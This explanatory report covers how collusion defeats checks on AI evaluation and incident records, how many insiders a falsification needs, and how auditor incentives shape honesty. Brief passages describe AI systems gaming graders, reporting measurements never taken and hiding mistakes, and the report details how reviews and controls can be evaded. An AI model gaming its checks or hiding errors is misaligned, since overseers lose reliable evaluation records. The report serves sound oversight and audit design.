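# Detecting collusion in falsified AI evaluation and incident records

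## What coordinated falsification is and why ordinary checks miss it

Companies that build AI systems test them before release and log what goes wrong afterwards. A test may measure whether a model can write working malware, or how often it refuses a dangerous request. The log covers cases of harm, near misses and actions the system took without permission. Managers rely on both kinds of record to decide whether to release a model, as do regulators, customers and insurers to judge the company. The company's own staff write most of these records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that approach has turned out in other industries.

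Falsification means knowingly making a record misleading. It becomes collusion when two or more people or organisations agree, even tacitly, to do this or to protect a record they know is false. Collusion can defeat most safeguards on records because they rely on one person checking another, which works only if the checker is honest.

### From task to release decision

Take an imaginary developer that wants to know whether its new model can break into computer networks. It has 40 hacking tasks, and its policy calls for extra safeguards if the model solves 20 or more. Job titles differ between companies, and some bring in outside testers, but the record grows in roughly these steps:

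| Step | What enters the record | Who writes it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The problem, the permitted tools, the conditions for a pass | Evaluation researcher | Head of the evaluation team |
| Run | Model version, settings, and a transcript of everything the model did | The harness (the software that presents tasks and collects answers), under an engineer's control | Often nobody |
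| Grade | Pass or fail for each task | A script, another model or a human grader | A researcher who checks a sample |
| Summary | The score, the number of attempts, any excluded runs | Evaluation researcher | Head of safety |
| System card (the document about a model that the developer publishes at release) | Selected results, in prose | Safety, policy and legal staff | Senior manager |
| Release decision | Minutes and sign-off | Staff of the release committee | Executives |

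Each step discards detail. A transcript can run to hundreds of pages. The grade reduces it to a pass or a fail, the summary turns 40 grades into one score, and the system card may mention that score in a single sentence. The executives who approve the release have normally read the summary but not the transcripts. Someone who changes a few grades can therefore make the release decision rest on a false score, even if everyone who signs off later is honest.

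### From first alert to official report

Some months after release, the same model is working for a customer and copies private files to an outside server without permission. Monitoring software raises an alert, or the customer complains. The engineer on duty opens an entry in the incident log with the time, the system and what she saw. An incident manager reviews the entry and assigns a severity, which usually determines who else in the company is told. Engineers then read the system's logs and write an account of the cause, and the head of their team approves it. If a law or contract requires an official report, lawyers and policy staff draft one from the engineers' account and an executive signs it.

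The regulator who receives that report reads a text several drafts away from the logs. A missing incident record is also harder to detect than a missing evaluation record. A developer plans its evaluations, so someone reading the plan may notice that one is missing, but nobody expects an incident on a given day. If the engineer never creates an entry, or the manager marks a serious event as trivial, later readers have no reason to ask for more.

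### Invention, alteration and omission

The crudest way to falsify a record is to invent it, as when an engineer enters grades for tasks that nobody ran. This happened at Kubient, an American advertising company that sold an AI tool for spotting fraudulent ad traffic. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Former CEO Of Kubient, Inc. Sentenced To Prison*, describes how the chief executive, Paul Roberts, had employees generate reports from the tool with invented figures and no data behind them. He used the reports to persuade the company's auditors that Kubient had done $1.3 million of work for another company, which accounted for more than 94 per cent of the 2020 revenue Kubient had reported when it went public. Roberts pleaded guilty to securities fraud and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Many people can help produce a false record while only a few collude.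 Kubient's employees may not have known what they were helping with, since PPC Land, in *Former Kubient CEO pleads guilty to accounting fraud scheme*, reports that Roberts described the documents to them as samples for potential investors.

Alteration starts from a real result. Suppose the model in the imaginary hacking test solved 23 of the 40 tasks, and someone re-marks four of the passes as failures. The score drops to 19, and the extra safeguards no longer apply. Developers benefit from low scores on tests of dangerous ability but from high scores on tests of refusals or general skill, so a reviewer has to know which direction favors the developer before looking for changed grades.

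A report can omit results and still contain only true numbers. The team might run the tasks once with poor tools and again with good ones, find that the model solves 17 the first time and 27 the second, and report only the 17. A dispute over Evolv, which makes AI weapons scanners for schools and stadiums, concerns an omission involving two organisations. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested the scanner and published a score of 2.84 out of 3. *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*, from BBC News, describes a private version of the report that gave the scanner only 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives.

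The research company IPVM reviewed more than a thousand pages of documents on the affair and, in *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, accused Evolv of paying for a test that it advertised as "fully independent", devising the criteria and editing the report. According to IPVM's account of the emails, Evolv's executives also asked NCS4 to remove certain results. These are IPVM's accusations, not a court's findings. According to WCNC Charlotte, the university released the private report by mistake, and IPVM obtained it through a public records request. Incident reports can also leave out important facts. Cruise, a robotaxi company, admitted in 2024 that it had filed a false incident report with a US safety regulator.

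### Error, choice of method and fabrication by the AI system

A record can be wrong by mistake, for example because a grading script rejected correct answers or an engineer tested the wrong version of the model. Auditors distinguish fraud from error by whether the act was intentional. *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), the fraud standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), uses this test. So does *AS 2401*, the equivalent standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies.

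Choices of method come closer to falsification. If the test environment crashes during six tasks, the team can drop them without falsifying anything, provided it wrote its rule on crashes beforehand, applied it to passes and failures alike, and disclosed the six. Critics may still dislike the choice. If the team drops the tasks because the model solved them, and doesn't disclose this, that is falsification by omission. People can move gradually from the first practice to the second. The PCAOB notes that false reporting need not begin with a grand plan, since managers may tell themselves that a misleading figure is merely an aggressive reading of complex rules. A team can also bias its results without falsifying them. If it looks for bugs only when a result is unwelcome, its results will be skewed in its favor, even though nobody agreed to mislead and nobody wrote an entry they believed to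 be false. An investigator would be wrong to call this collusion, but the record still needs correcting.

The AI system itself can also make a record false. A model under test may trigger the grader's pass signal without doing the task, or report a measurement it never took. The harness then stores the answer unaltered, and staff publish the score in good faith. OpenAI and other developers disclosed a good deal of misbehaviour by their models in 2026, and a New York Times article that DT Next reprinted describes incidents in which OpenAI's systems hid mistakes and made up data without being told to. Such a record involves no human collusion, but it becomes falsification when people who have learned of the problem keep presenting the score as sound.

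### Why the second signature stops helping

Some arithmetic with invented figures shows what collusion does to layered review. Three people check a record, each of them misses a given falsehood one time in five, and they work independently. All three will miss it with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If two of the three belong to the scheme, only the remaining reviewer can catch the falsehood, and it gets through 20 per cent of the time, which is 25 times as often. The file looks the same in either case, with three signatures on it. Layered review owes its value to that multiplication, and the multiplication holds only while the reviewers fail independently. (Honest reviewers who all trust the same summary lose part of the benefit as well.)

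Documents and colleagues outside a lone forger's control can expose him. If one engineer changes passes to failures in the grades, the transcripts still show the passes, and the colleague who ran the harness may remember them. If the two collude, the colleague can edit the transcripts to match and give the same explanation as the engineer when an auditor asks why the score is lower than the previous model's. The transcripts and the colleague's account would ordinarily count as corroboration, but here both come from the people whose honesty is in question.

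The PCAOB describes close equivalents in accounting. Several employees may give the auditor the same misleading explanation of an odd figure, or produce false evidence that the company's controls have been working. An outside party colluding with management may send the auditor a false confirmation.

Kubient's case shows that an outside party's confirmation can be weak evidence even before anyone proves that the party lied. According to the allegations of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, as summarised in Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from SEC Fraud Charges*, an employee warned that Kubient had not scanned the customers' data as agreed. The SEC alleges that Roberts then emailed the customers and offered to test the data again, and that they replied that they were satisfied with the reports they had. Their reply could not show whether the tests had taken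 place. By the prosecutors' account, Kubient and the other company had also paid each other for services that neither provided, so the other company had little reason to complain.

The SEC, in *Paul D. Roberts, Joshua A. Weiss, and Grainne M. Coen* (2024), also announced charges against Kubient's finance chief and the chair of the board's audit committee, which oversees the auditors. If these still unproven charges are right, two people whose jobs included catching such a scheme helped conceal it. The finance chief later accepted a civil judgment without admitting the claims, and his lawyer denies that he acted improperly.

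### What an audit can promise

The IAASB warns that collusion may lead an auditor to find evidence persuasive "when it is, in fact, false". According to the board, an auditor's chance of detecting a fraud depends on how skilled and senior the perpetrators are, how much they collude, how often and how extensively they manipulate the records, and how large the individual amounts are. Seniority matters because managers can override controls that bind everyone else. The board's examples of override include tampering with event logs and working through shared logins, which hide who did what. An AI company has the same problem if its engineers run evaluations from a shared account.

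A financial audit gives "reasonable assurance", which the IAASB describes as high but not absolute, and even a properly planned audit can miss fraud. The PCAOB gives practical reasons for this. Auditors rarely authenticate documents and have no special training in it, and a procedure that is good at finding mistakes may be poor at finding fraud. For example, a reviewer who re-adds a column of grades will catch an addition error but not false grades that add up correctly.

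The revised international auditing standard on fraud, ISA 240, applies to audits of periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. The IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that the board separated the auditor's responsibilities from the limits of an audit so that readers do not confuse the two. Under the standard, those limits do not entitle an auditor to settle for less than persuasive evidence.

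Both standards govern financial statements, and AI auditors have far less to rely on. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers grant auditors access through one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and standards for AI audits are only beginning to form. They propose four levels of assurance for these audits, and an auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and judge the upper two not yet feasible, so a clean AI audit today cannot rule out deception, even if the auditor did everything well.

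### How often fraudsters work together

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) publishes figures on this every two years. For *Occupational Fraud 2026*, it surveyed its certified examiners online between July and September 2025. Each described the largest case of workplace fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure they had identified the perpetrators. The ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402.

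| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Range of the middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1,600,000 |

Nearly half the cases involved collusion, and the median loss from frauds by three or more people was almost six times the median for lone fraudsters. But the ranges overlap a great deal. A quarter of lone fraudsters caused losses of $250,000 or more, twice the median for pairs. The ACFE attributes the difference partly to groups being better able to get round controls. That is plausible, but the figures don't prove it. A large fraud may simply need more people, and executives, who cause the largest losses, are also the best placed to recruit subordinates.

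Examiners named other employees as accomplices most often (48 per cent), followed by vendors (29 per cent). Schemes involving outsiders cost more. The median was $240,000 when vendors took part and $372,000 when customers did, compared with $200,000 for other employees. These figures are relevant to AI because an outside evaluator that depends on a developer's fees is commercially one of its vendors.

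All of these frauds were detected, 43 per cent of them through a tip. A group whose members all keep quiet is less likely to appear in the figures, so the true share of collusion could be higher. It could also be lower, because the examiners reported their largest cases, which tend to have more perpetrators. This table can't be used to estimate the rate of collusion at AI companies.

The ACFE survey is also an imperfect comparison because it counts fraud that people commit against the organisation they work for. Staff who falsify an evaluation so that a model ships on time believe they are acting for their employer, and the people they deceive are outside the company, so the employer has much less reason to investigate. The closest category in the survey is financial statement fraud, where insiders misstate the company's own results. It made up only 6 per cent of cases, but more than half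 of those had several perpetrators.

### The evidence from AI companies

Kubient and Evolv both sold products that used AI, but neither case involved frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The article that DT Next reprinted concerns a frontier developer, OpenAI. It reports that two employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. OpenAI's spokesman said the company takes safety concerns seriously. The PCAOB identifies this sort of pressure as one of the conditions generally present when fraud occurs, but many honest companies face it too, and the article does not accuse anyone at OpenAI of falsifying a record.

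Outsiders would struggle to detect coordinated falsification of AI evaluation or incident records. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers rarely publish enough detail to show whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. The small number of proven cases in AI is therefore poor evidence that falsification is rare, though it doesn't suggest that falsification is common. Investigators learned most of what they know about catching colluders from cases in older industries, where people had signed each other's paperwork for years.

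## Working out who must take part, and dividing duties

The collusion threshold is the fewest people who would have to cooperate to get a given false record past the existing checks. Anyone who wants to prevent collusion, or to judge whether it took place, needs to know this number. It has to be worked out separately for each false record, because at the same company hiding a bad score may take two people and hiding an entire test run may take four.

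### Finding the threshold

The work starts with a list of false statements that would change a decision. For the imaginary developer with 40 hacking tasks, these include "the model solved 19 tasks" when it solved 23, "the model had its best tools" when it had poor ones, and "there was only one run" when there were two. A worry such as "the safety team may be unreliable" is too vague to trace through a filing system.

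For each statement, the investigator lists everyone who can create the record, change it, select what goes into it, approve it or contradict it. Job titles don't reliably identify these people. The storage system's permission settings show who can write to each file, which may include people nobody considered part of the evaluation, such as a contractor who maintains the servers. People who could contradict a record, such as an engineer who happened to watch the run, are easy to forget because they sign nothing. Beside each name, the investigator notes the files that person can write to and the manager they report to.

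The next step is to trace every route by which the falsehood could enter the record. On each route, some people must act, and others would notice during their normal duties and so must agree to keep quiet. The number of people a route needs is the total in these two groups, counting anyone in both only once. The threshold is the smallest such number across all the routes.

An approver who sees only a doctored summary is in neither set, because the schemers can deceive him instead of recruiting him. The same is true of a reviewer who is allowed to open the transcripts but never does. A record with six signatures can therefore have a threshold of one.

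### Five people and one password

Suppose the developer divides the hacking test among five people.

| Role | Can write to | Reports to | Required check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task author | Tasks and pass conditions, until the run starts | Head of evaluations | Confirms the settings before each run |
| Run operator | Harness settings, but not stored transcripts | Head of engineering | Confirms that every task ran |
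| Grader | Grade table | Head of evaluations | Reads every transcript |
| Analyst | Summary | Head of evaluations | Compares 20 randomly chosen grades with the transcripts |
| Approver | Sign-off | Chief executive | Checks the summary's total against the grade table |

To turn 23 passes into 19, the grader can re-mark four of them. The analyst will probably notice, so the grader needs the analyst's help, and the threshold is two people. The grader could instead act alone, with about a 5 per cent chance that none of the four altered grades is among the 20 the analyst checks. If the analyst checked only ten, the chance would be 30 per cent. An investigator should write such odds next to the threshold, because some people will take a 30 per cent chance.

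Claiming that the model had its best tools when it had poor ones also takes two people: the run operator and the task author who confirmed the settings. Concealing a second run is harder because the task author, operator, grader and analyst all worked on it. If all four receive the final summary, they must all stay silent.

A shared administrator account that can write to every file, with a password that several engineers know, would lower the threshold to one. After the grader finishes, one of the engineers could edit four transcripts and the four matching grades. The analyst would find that the grades and transcripts agree, and the approver's total would add up, so nobody would notice unless the grader happened to look at her grades again. The person who made the edits may be a systems engineer who isn't in the table. The account is less useful for hiding the second run, because someone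 could use it to delete the files but four people would still remember the work.

Personal accounts, with administrator rights that a second person must grant for each session, bring the threshold back to two. So does a cheaper measure: the grader keeps her own copy of the grades, out of the administrators' reach, and compares it with the final table. (Technical protection for the files themselves is a subject of its own.)

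The method also works for incident records. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties on severe risks, lists automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press as ways a possible incident may come to light. The number of people needed to hide an incident depends on the channel. If an alert reaches only the engineer on duty, she can hide it alone. If a customer also complained, she needs the help of whoever handles complaints, and even then the customer can go to a journalist. Copying every alert to someone in another department takes little effort and means the engineer can no longer hide one without that person's help.

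### When one manager can press everyone

A threshold of three people makes falsification unlikely if each is unlikely to cooperate and they decide independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that each has a 0.05 probability of agreeing to falsify a record. The chance that all three agree is then 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000.

Now suppose that 2 per cent of the time a manager leans on all three to get the model released, and that each then agrees with a probability of 0.6. The chance that all three agree becomes

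0.02 × 0.6³ + 0.98 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0044,

or about one in 225, some 35 times higher.

An employer who assessed the three people one at a time would barely notice the difference. Averaged over both situations, each agrees with a probability of 0.061 instead of 0.05. Cubing 0.061 gives a probability of about 0.00023 that all three agree, which is still about 20 times too low because they tend to agree together.

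On the same figures, adding a fourth reviewer under the same manager, equally open to pressure, lowers the chance that everyone colludes only from 0.0044 to 0.0026. Adding one whom the manager cannot press, and who agrees to collude with a probability of 0.05, lowers it to about 0.0002. If the original three did collude, the probability that the manager was pressing them is 97 per cent. Real cases won't have these exact probabilities, but an investigator who finds three colluders should ask who was in a position to press all of them.

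A launch date, a bonus tied to release, or shares in the company can pressure a whole team at once without anyone giving an order. Employees in different departments who all own stock share a motive that doesn't appear on an organisation chart.

### What each control adds, and how it fails

Separate reporting lines reduce common pressure. In the example, the grader and the analyst both report to the head of evaluations, so one person can pressure both people needed to change the score. Moving the analyst to another department would prevent this below the level where the two reporting lines meet, which in most companies is the chief executive.

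A dispute about OpenAI shows why reporting lines matter. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson denied this and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. Such an arrangement can protect staff, since a senior safety executive may be better able to resist a product manager than three separate leads would be. But it also gives the three leads the same superior, so a calculation that treats them as independent would be wrong. Nothing in the dispute suggests that anyone pressed them to falsify a result.

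Two-person approval adds one to the threshold if the second person must look at the evidence and the first cannot choose who it will be, but it adds nothing if the second person signs on trust. Colleagues who regularly approve each other's work can also trade favors, because each can make the other's work difficult. AI developers already use this control for model weights, the files that contain a trained model. OpenAI lists multi-party approval among its protections for them, and Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 plan for "multi-party authorization" of access. Changing a grade after it is first entered could require the same two approvals.

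OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes a more demanding form of review for training. It argues that a team should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The ideal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that someone other than the document's author must look for holes in the argument and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run.

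Giving each reviewer a veto is stronger than a majority vote, because schemers who cannot deceive the reviewers must win over every one of them. But if the reviewers see only the safety case and the dissent, and both rest on the same false transcripts, the vetoes don't increase the number of people who must collude. The dissenter is the more useful obstacle if he can open the raw files and doesn't report to the manager whose run he is criticising. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't govern the decision to release a model.

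Graders who don't know which model they are grading cannot easily favor it. They also can't re-mark the four passes that matter if they don't know the score so far or the limit the company hopes to stay under. Blinding fails when the model names itself in the transcript, when only one model is under test that week, or when the run operator tells the grader which model it is. Removing the names and mixing in transcripts from older models helps with the first two problems. The colluders then also need whoever holds the key linking transcripts to models, which raises the minimum number of people who must collude by one. If a script or another AI model does the grading, whoever writes its instructions counts as the grader, and that person usually knows the model, the score and the limit.

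Fixing release limits before testing stops people from changing them once they know the score. Without a fixed limit, a team that wants to avoid extra safeguards at 23 passes can do so without changing any grades, by deciding afterwards that the limit should be 25. In practice, developers fix their limits only in part. OpenAI determines in advance what levels of performance would indicate that a model may have reached a new tier of risk, but the final determination also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot currently specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

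Companies have honest reasons to leave room for judgment, because models improve quickly and tests become outdated. When Anthropic judged in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, it admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Judgment can also make a company more cautious, as when OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot rule the possibility out. But a favorable judgment can have the same effect as a false score without anyone altering a file. A company that departs from its limit should therefore record the original limit, the reason for the departure and the name of whoever proposed it, and someone outside the evaluation team should have to agree.

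Setting the limit in advance is of little use if the method can still change. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as taking the best of several attempts. It considered the risk of a serious underestimate low, and nothing suggests bad faith, but someone acting in bad faith could deliberately leave out the same steps. The number of attempts, the tools and the rule for excluding runs need to be recorded before the first run, along with the limit.

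Rotation and compulsory leave work by giving old files to a new person. They are most effective against schemes that need regular upkeep, such as one in which a clerk must cover last month's theft with this month's payments. A falsified evaluation may need no upkeep once the grades and transcripts agree, so the forger's replacement will find records that look in order. For leave to catch anything, the replacement has to regrade some of the absent person's past work, and the company has to suspend the absent person's access so that he cannot alter records while away. In a team of five specialists, rotation also soon means that everyone has worked on everyone else's records and has some reason to defend them.

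### How OpenAI and Anthropic approve their own results

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the central role to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group works from written reports, assesses the remaining risk and advises the leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

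Separating advice from decisions in this way makes it harder for an executive to present a commercial choice as a technical finding. It protects less well against a false report, because everyone from the advisory group upwards may rely on the same document. The arrangement may also change soon, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI is preparing another version of the framework. OpenAI has since given more people the means to contradict its records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes outside assessors who will receive evaluation data and talk to the engineers responsible.

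Anthropic's policy is detailed enough to test against the procedure. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report explaining the dangers of its models and its reasons for accepting them. A falsified report could, for example, state that a model falls well short of automating AI research when the tests showed otherwise.

| Power over the record | Who holds it under Anthropic's policy |
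|---|---|
| Create and select | Internal experts, who assess the risks and draft the report |
| Approve | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy |
| Learn of the decision afterwards | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body |
| Contradict | Colleagues who give feedback, at least 200 employees who receive the unredacted report, and any external reviewers |

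Anthropic does not specify in the policy how the experts divide running, grading and writing, or who can edit the stored results. If one expert did all three jobs and nobody else opened the transcripts, the threshold would be one person, and the two executives would approve the false statement in good faith. Anthropic may well divide the work further in practice, but an auditor would have to see the permission settings to find out.

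The 200 readers can catch some falsehoods. They can criticize weak reasoning, and any of them who worked on the tests would notice a missing result. But a reader who never saw the transcripts cannot tell that a 23 was changed to a 19.

If the pressure comes from the top, the people applying it may also control what the board and the trust hear. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination and pass the report and the internal feedback on to the board and the trust. Explicit approval from the board and the trust is needed only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those that other developers already impose. Otherwise, they hear of the decision from the same two people after it has been made. Regular briefings for the trust, and a channel through which staff can report breaches anonymously, give them some chance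 of hearing a different account.

The weakest point is the rule on external review. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out important information. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. So the false statement in this example would also remove Anthropic's obligation to have an outsider check it. Anthropic partly closed this gap in April 2026, when it gave the trust the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers. The trust can use that power whatever the tests appear to show, but it needs some reason to suspect them.

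Two other checks offer less protection against this lie than they appear to. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right, so a false figure that went through the proper steps would pass. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the risk assessment. An AI reviewer may catch poor arguments that tired colleagues miss, but it doesn't increase the number of people needed to carry out the lie if the person who drafted the report also chooses what the model reads.

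GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's February 2026 version, welcomes the Risk Reports for their transparency but says they "still largely rely on self-reporting". When AI can automate research, Anthropic intends to collect logs of all critical development work in one place and have AI search them for signs of trouble, including concerning behavior by insiders. This could reduce the reliance on self-reporting inside the company, because a forger would have to falsify the logs as well as the grades. Whoever administers the logs would become the most important person on the investigator's list, and should not report to the head of evaluations.

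<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: the researcher found no sources for Weisel and Shalvi, Leib and colleagues, the four-eyes experiments, Tirole's model or Google DeepMind's framework, and advised new research before anyone writes those parts. They are therefore missing here. The remarks on blind grading, rotation and leave are reasoning, not reported evidence. -->

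## Choosing, paying and checking outside auditors

An outside auditor can raise the collusion threshold because she doesn't work for the developer's executives. But in most industries, the company under audit chooses its auditor, pays her, decides what she may see and can replace her the next year. An auditor who depends on the company this much may protect a false record even if nobody offers her a bribe.

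The imaginary developer's model solved 23 of 40 hacking tasks, and a score of 20 would require extra safeguards. Before hiring an auditor, the developer asks several firms how they treat tasks disrupted by technical faults and picks the one with the most lenient answer. Its staff then tell the auditor that faults spoiled four of the passes. She could demand the raw transcripts, but that would delay the release, and her contract is up for renewal in the spring. She accepts the explanation, and the developer publishes a score of 19. If she suspected that the explanation was false, she has joined the scheme. If she simply never checked, the staff have deceived her, and requiring her signature has not increased the number of people who must collude to falsify the score.

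Letting developers choose their auditors can skew published audits in the developers' favor, even if every auditor is sincere and none changes her standards. Some auditors are stricter than others, and the lenient ones get most of the work.

The developer's control over access creates another problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor's report can be accurate about the system she examined and still mislead readers about the company. She may test the best-behaved model while staff use a riskier one internally, or test a model with settings that the developer changes before customers get it.

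### Changing the auditors' incentives in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited in three seasons, took readings and reported them to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules included some sensible safeguards: a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

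Plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. With fees that low, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with the regulator. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to be subject to the audit rule, randomly placed 233 under new rules, and left the other 240 under the existing ones.

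| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | Whatever the two agree, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew of | 20 per cent of readings, without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year |

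Staff from engineering colleges carried out the repeat measurements, which the researchers called backchecks, on the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. The colleges' own audits covered only a different class of plants, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked. In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

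These parts support one another. Random assignment stops a plant from choosing a lenient auditor, but an auditor the plant can't refuse could demand extra money for a good report, so the fee has to be fixed too. A generous fee does little unless someone checks the work, since a dishonest auditor can keep the money and invent the readings. Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the job properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more, but the reform raised the average fee by only about 21,000, so the higher fee alone didn't cover the average auditor's extra cost.

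### What the auditors had been reporting

To compare reported pollution with actual pollution, the researchers also sent backcheckers to a sample of the ordinary plants near the end of the second year, without telling the auditors. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit and that 73 per cent of all plants were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The backcheckers found 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent over the limit.

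The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the backchecks showed no such cluster. Honest readings can cluster there if plants clean up only as much as the law demands, or if the regulator set the limit at a level most of them could already meet, but either cause would have produced the same cluster in the backchecks. The backcheckers also found more plants with very low pollution than the auditors had reported. Auditors seem to have written down a number just below the limit by default, even when a real measurement would have made their client look better.

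Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the ordinary auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors working under the reform still placed 39 per cent of plants in the narrow band for airborne particles, where the backchecks found 14 per cent.

Some firms audited plants under the old and new rules at the same time, 9 firms in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new rules. They knew how to measure pollution and changed what they reported when their incentives changed. Better auditors may also have volunteered for the better-paid work, but that can't explain this difference, because it compares the same firms under both sets of rules.

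Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found their pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was mostly in water pollution, and a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters and many of them remained over the limit. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times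 the limit.

### What carries over to AI audits

The experiment supports the idea that an auditor's honesty depends heavily on who hires her and who checks her work. It can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced the parts as a package. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. That suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so another change at the same time could explain the rise. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the backcheckers might eventually begin colluding with the auditors.

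A pollution reading is easier to check than an AI evaluation, because two competent teams using the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney. Competent teams testing a model's hacking ability may get quite different scores if one gives the model better tools or more attempts. The team that did the better work could then lose an accuracy bonus. People need to agree on the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts before anyone can pay AI auditors for accuracy.

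The Gujarat auditors could visit the plant and take a sample, whereas an AI auditor usually works through access the developer provides. The experiment didn't change what auditors could see. It also didn't stop plants from preparing for a visit, since plants in both groups knew the date in advance and could run their pollution controls properly that day. An AI developer could similarly give the auditor a specially prepared version of its model.

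About 30 per cent of the plants in the study submitted no audit in a given year, and the reform did not noticeably change that. In the comparison group, the most polluting plants seem to have been the most likely to submit none. Changing how auditors are paid does not stop companies from avoiding audits altogether.

The plants had reason to care about the auditors' reports, since the regulator had cut off power or water to about a tenth of them in the year before the study. An honest AI audit may change little if nobody who reads it can delay a release or impose a penalty. The fees came from research funds, so the experiment doesn't show how an industry would react to having to fund the pool itself.

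### Four levels of assurance

Auditors should be open about how much deception their work could have missed. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, each of which combines a degree of access with a set of methods.

| Level | Access | Main methods | Rough cost | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities; interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment |
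| 2, moderate | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of test logs; past incidents; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the developer's evaluations; checking that the audited model is the one in use | $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
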